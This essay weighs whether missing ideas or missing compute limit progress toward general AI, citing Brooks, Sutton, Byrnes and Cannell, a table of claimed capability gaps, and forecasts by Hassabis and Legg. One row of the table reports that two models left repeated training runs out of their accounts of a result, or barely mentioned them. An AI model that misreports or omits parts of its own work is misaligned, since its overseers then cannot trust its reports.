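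No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly. Both use a sum over programs, some of which run forever without printing anything further. No general method can identify all of these programs, so no computer can calculate the sum exactly. Hutter's bounded version of AIXI considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps, which takes roughly t · 2^l steps for every action. With l = 300, about the length of a 38-character line of text, 2^l is 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

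A formulation can be useful even if it is impossible to compute exactly, as the joint probability in SLAM usually is. Roboticists approximated that probability and exploited its sparse structure, but AIXI covers every computable world and so has no such structure. Researchers also dispute whether AIXI states the problem of general intelligence correctly, because the weights it gives to possible worlds depend on the choice of programming language and it does not specify where the agent's reward comes from. The argument from SLAM is stronger if researchers still lack a version of the problem that is general enough to matter and restricted enough to compute.

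### Known physics and unknown worlds

The claim that computers need a stated problem is ambiguous, because "formulation" can mean a model of the domain or only an objective. Simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) has both. Geometry determines what a camera at a known pose will see, so a program can invert that relation to find the pose. Nobody has comparable equations for what makes a photograph a picture of a cat, or for which word comes next in a contract. Image recognition and language modeling still advanced enormously with only an objective, such as reducing the number of wrong labels or the loss on unseen text.

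The argument therefore fails if "stated" means "modelled", because learned networks can supply a model that no person could write down. If "stated" means "given an objective", the question is whether a collection of partial objectives adds up to general intelligence. Next-word prediction covers many skills, and objectives based on checkable answers cover more. A defender of the argument can point to Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which failed at open research questions, where they had no score to improve.

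SLAM also differs from general intelligence in where training labels can come from, which supports the argument. VGGT does not use the equations at run time, but its training labels came largely from bundle adjustment and rendered scenes. No equation can label examples of good judgement, and the nearest substitute is what people have written.

### The case that ideas are missing

Brooks argues from the history of other hard problems that "some things just take a long time". Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916. Rainer Weiss sketched the successful detection method in 1967, when lasers and computers were already in commercial use, but physicists did not detect a wave until 2015. Controlled fusion and chemistry also took far longer than enthusiasts expected. Brooks suspects that human-level AI is much more complex than any of these. On a rough scale of his own, he gave four approaches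 to AI, including neural networks, eight or nine points each and a human child 600.

Brooks's examples from 2018 have held up poorly. A Google network had captioned a photograph as young people playing Frisbee, and Brooks pointed out that it could not identify the shape of a Frisbee or determine whether a person can eat one. Language models now routinely answer such questions. He also cited P versus NP as a problem that required only thinking, and said nobody would dare to predict when it would be solved. It is still open, but AI systems have since proved its algebraic counterpart. Brooks has also written that each new wave of enthusiasts, including the one around generative AI, believes it has finally solved AI.

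Steven Byrnes also thinks an idea is missing, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) defends a scenario in which a small team with very little compute takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes takes the small gains in language models since the Transformer as evidence that people who pursue a given approach quickly get close to the best efficiency it allows, rather than continuing to find large gains over thousands of person-years of work. If so, the method that follows language models would also become efficient soon after its discovery. He expects that method to need no training data for its capabilities and so little compute that researchers could test changes rapidly.

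Byrnes does not consider this analogy strong evidence. In a passage that a critic quotes in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, he also concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that "could have happened" many years earlier. His exceptions include the torpedo-shaped baseball bat of 2025. The SLAM convergence theorem is a better example, but roboticists still needed faster computers or sparse methods to benefit from it on large maps. None of the earlier cases resembles a general method that reached its full ability with almost no compute.

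### The case that computation decides

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers build their own knowledge into a program because this helps during a project, while computing power seems constant. If computers double in speed every two years, they become less than three times as fast over a three-year project but about a thousand times as fast over twenty years. By then the built-in knowledge has become an obstacle, and a simpler method that uses search or learning overtakes the program.

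Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. He also advises researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space and objects. The SLAM formulation builds in such ideas. VGGT partly supports his argument, and so does Stockfish, which replaced its handwritten formula, but both kept some of the older methods.

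In *A Better Lesson* (2019), Brooks replied that learning still relies on human ingenuity, but in different places. People built assumptions about images into convolutional networks, and they choose the architecture, the training schedule and the labels. The labelling pipeline behind VGGT-Ω, which uses COLMAP and a chain of filters, fits this description well. Brooks also objected to the amount of power used. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a brain uses 20.

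The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. Sutton, the best-known advocate of computation, never claimed that computing power alone would be enough, and he thinks the next step needs a new algorithm. He told Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) that "you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation". He calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They absorbed the internet and scaled enormously, but he expects their reliance on human knowledge to hold them back eventually. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that systems that learn from their own experience could overtake language models.

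Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, made a more direct case for hardware in 2022. He proposed that the ability of a well-designed brain or neural network depends mainly on its total learning compute, P = C · T, where C is operations per unit of time and T is the length of training. He estimated this compute at 5 × 10¹⁷ operations for AlexNet, 2 × 10²¹ for a cat's brain, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 10²⁵ for a human brain. Extrapolating the growth of training compute, he expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2032, with about a 75% chance by 2032.

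The formula explains a great deal with one variable, but Cannell ranked the systems by judgement, and his estimates for brains are uncertain by about a factor of ten. Operations improve ability only when a good learning method uses them. His table also included the computers that maintain the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which had performed 5 × 10²⁸ operations without learning anything. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, more than Cannell's figure for a human brain, but it could not do the full range of human cognitive work. Reaching the estimated compute of a brain was therefore not enough to match human ability. This is consistent with Cannell's view, since he treated compute as a limit on ability and expected that some new algorithms would be necessary.

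### A 2015 debate as a forecast

Cannell had defended a simpler version of this view in an online debate in 2015. He said that Bayesian inference already gave researchers the mathematics of learning, and that the remaining difficulty was running it efficiently at scale. A critic answered that nobody in machine learning took seriously the idea of just building bigger networks. The critic argued that a brain-sized network would memorise its training examples, whereas a child learns what an apple is from a few. The critic also doubted that the usual objective for predicting unlabelled data would work outside text, and had never seen a program generate realistic images or speech.

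Cannell's forecast was more accurate on the main point. As training compute for language models grew, the loss on unseen text kept falling, which could not happen if the models only memorised. Programs that generate realistic pictures and speech became common products within a decade.

The critic was right about data. A brain-sized network trained on the labelled datasets of 2015 would probably have memorised them, and the Chinchilla results later confirmed that training text has to grow along with parameters. The critic was also right that the mathematics was unfinished. The Transformer appeared two years after the debate, though Cannell could argue that its advantage was efficiency. He would have more trouble explaining reinforcement learning on checkable answers that way, because it changed what the models learned to do.

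Bayesian inference was a known formulation in the same sense as Solomonoff's rule. Researchers still did not know which approximation would work, and they spent the next decade on that question.

### Which gaps have closed

Lists of missing abilities are more useful than general pessimism because people can check them. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) lists learning from few examples, continuous learning, judgement and insight, but acknowledges that nobody can say exactly what is missing. Other lists add planning, learning from video, generalisation and reliability. Brooks complained in 2018 that neural networks were terrible at spatial understanding.

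| Claimed gap | Evidence by late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial understanding | VGGT estimated camera poses better than the standard classical pipeline on sparse photographs, but did much worse than a hybrid on drone recordings | Mostly closed |
| Inferring a rule from a few examples | The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months | Closed for puzzles |
| Exploring and planning in unfamiliar settings | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup | Closed for small games |
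| Projects longer than about two hours | The best models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more | Closing |
| Learning from unlabelled video | It lowered VGGT-Ω's error only from 0.073 to 0.070 | Open |
| Judging which questions matter | Models did worse than human researchers at choosing between proposals | Open |
| Reliability | Two models left repeated training runs out of their account of a result or barely mentioned them | Open |
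| Continual learning | A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it | Open |

Second Thoughts argued that if models could really learn a new idea from examples in a prompt, they should be able to solve ARC-AGI puzzles, which they could not do at the time. Models can now solve these puzzles, which undercuts that argument. But they still need trillions of tokens of training first, and a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours while the self-driving company Waymo has logged millions. The comparison understates how much experience the teenager needs, because it leaves out about sixteen years of watching and moving through the world. Even so, nobody has a general learning program that could spend sixteen years that way and then learn to drive in 100 hours.

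The trend in task length has also held up. In August 2025 the longest software tasks that models could complete took people about two hours, and that length had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate it would reach about ten hours after sixteen months, which is close to what models manage now. Longer tasks are harder to train on because each attempt gives only about one bit of information, whether it succeeded or failed, so a model practising month-long projects would get about one bit a month. A company can get a thousand bits by running a thousand copies in parallel, but this substitutes expensive compute for a better method.

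Continual learning comes up most persistently on these lists. When a network trains on one new example, the update can damage what it already knew, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Companies avoid this by collecting examples from many users and training on them together, but that does not help a single user who wants to teach a model something specific. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of Oak Lab, calls this "absolutely an algorithmic gap". Their proposed solution gives every weight its own learning rate, which the network also learns, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. It also keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety the network started with.

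Models can partly compensate by carrying their reasoning forward, as GPT-6 Astra did in the adapted setup of ARC-AGI-3. But it did so only within one game at a time, which is little evidence of whether an assistant could improve over a year in a job.

Sutton also said in 2026 that no AI system had learned a model of its world and then planned with it. DeepMind's MuZero did this for board games and Atari games in 2019, so Javed's narrower claim that no system does it with abstractions it discovered itself is more accurate. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing whether a system can do this, although the models start each game with concepts they learned from human text.

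Most of the open items are easy to state. Continual learning, for example, means keeping old skills while acquiring new ones from a single stream of experience, and researchers can measure it. They lack an algorithm that does it well, or training signals. Judgement is the exception, because people disagree about what counts as a good question, and the argument from SLAM is strongest there.

### The case that the bottleneck moves

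Davison wrote that for SLAM, "Co-design of algorithms, processors and sensors will be needed", and one reader of Brooks's reply to Sutton thought that hardware and software "evolve in tandem". On this view, whether ideas or hardware limit AI depends on what people have already fixed.

The history of machine learning fits this argument well. Convolutional networks were held back by a lack of labelled photographs and powerful enough chips. Language modelling already had the chips but lacked a suitable architecture until the Transformer. After that, the main limits were how compute was divided between parameters and training text, and then the training objective.

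The view that the bottleneck shifts between ideas and hardware can explain any history after the fact, so it is useful only if its holders name the next limit in advance. Evidence on AI research suggests two candidates, compute for experiments and the judgement to choose among them, which imply different investments. If AI systems take over more of the research, the limit could also move faster than anyone can measure it. Still, this view explains how the same researchers can be right that ideas are the limit in one year and that hardware is the limit a few years later.

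### Tests that could separate the views

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it derives general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal describes the proposal in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026).

The date is well chosen because physicists already had special relativity and Einstein's insight that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region. Mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. The formulation was still missing, and Einstein's 1911 calculation of how far the Sun bends starlight gave half the right value.

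Success would be strong evidence that a machine can supply a missing formulation, but failure would be harder to interpret, because the surviving text from before 1911 is almost certainly much smaller than the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's model, and nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. Modern prefaces, misdated scans or the choices of developers who know the answer could also leak it. The test would be more informative if researchers ran one method at several sizes. If larger runs came steadily closer to the answer, that would favour Sutton and Cannell. If size made no difference and a new method succeeded, that would favour Brooks.

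Byrnes's view needs a different test, because a demonstration of general intelligence on a few chips would settle the matter, but the lack of one in any given year proves little. Once a working system exists, researchers could repeat the time-leap experiments from chess by testing the new method on 2015 hardware. If it would have worked then, ideas were the bottleneck all along.

Forecasts show how soon the forecasters expect general intelligence, but they don't help decide between the views. The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, and quoted him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer." He uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. On 25 November 2026, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according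 to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses the term for an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. This is a lower bar than Hassabis's, which includes abilities few people have, such as being able to derive general relativity.

In 2007 Legg and Hutter formally defined a machine's intelligence as its expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. Like AIXI, this measure is impossible to compute, and Legg's forecast relies on the looser definition. Both men work for a company that sells AI. Brooks, whose guess is hundreds of years, has spent decades watching such forecasts fail. Legg's forecast has the earliest deadline, the end of 2027.
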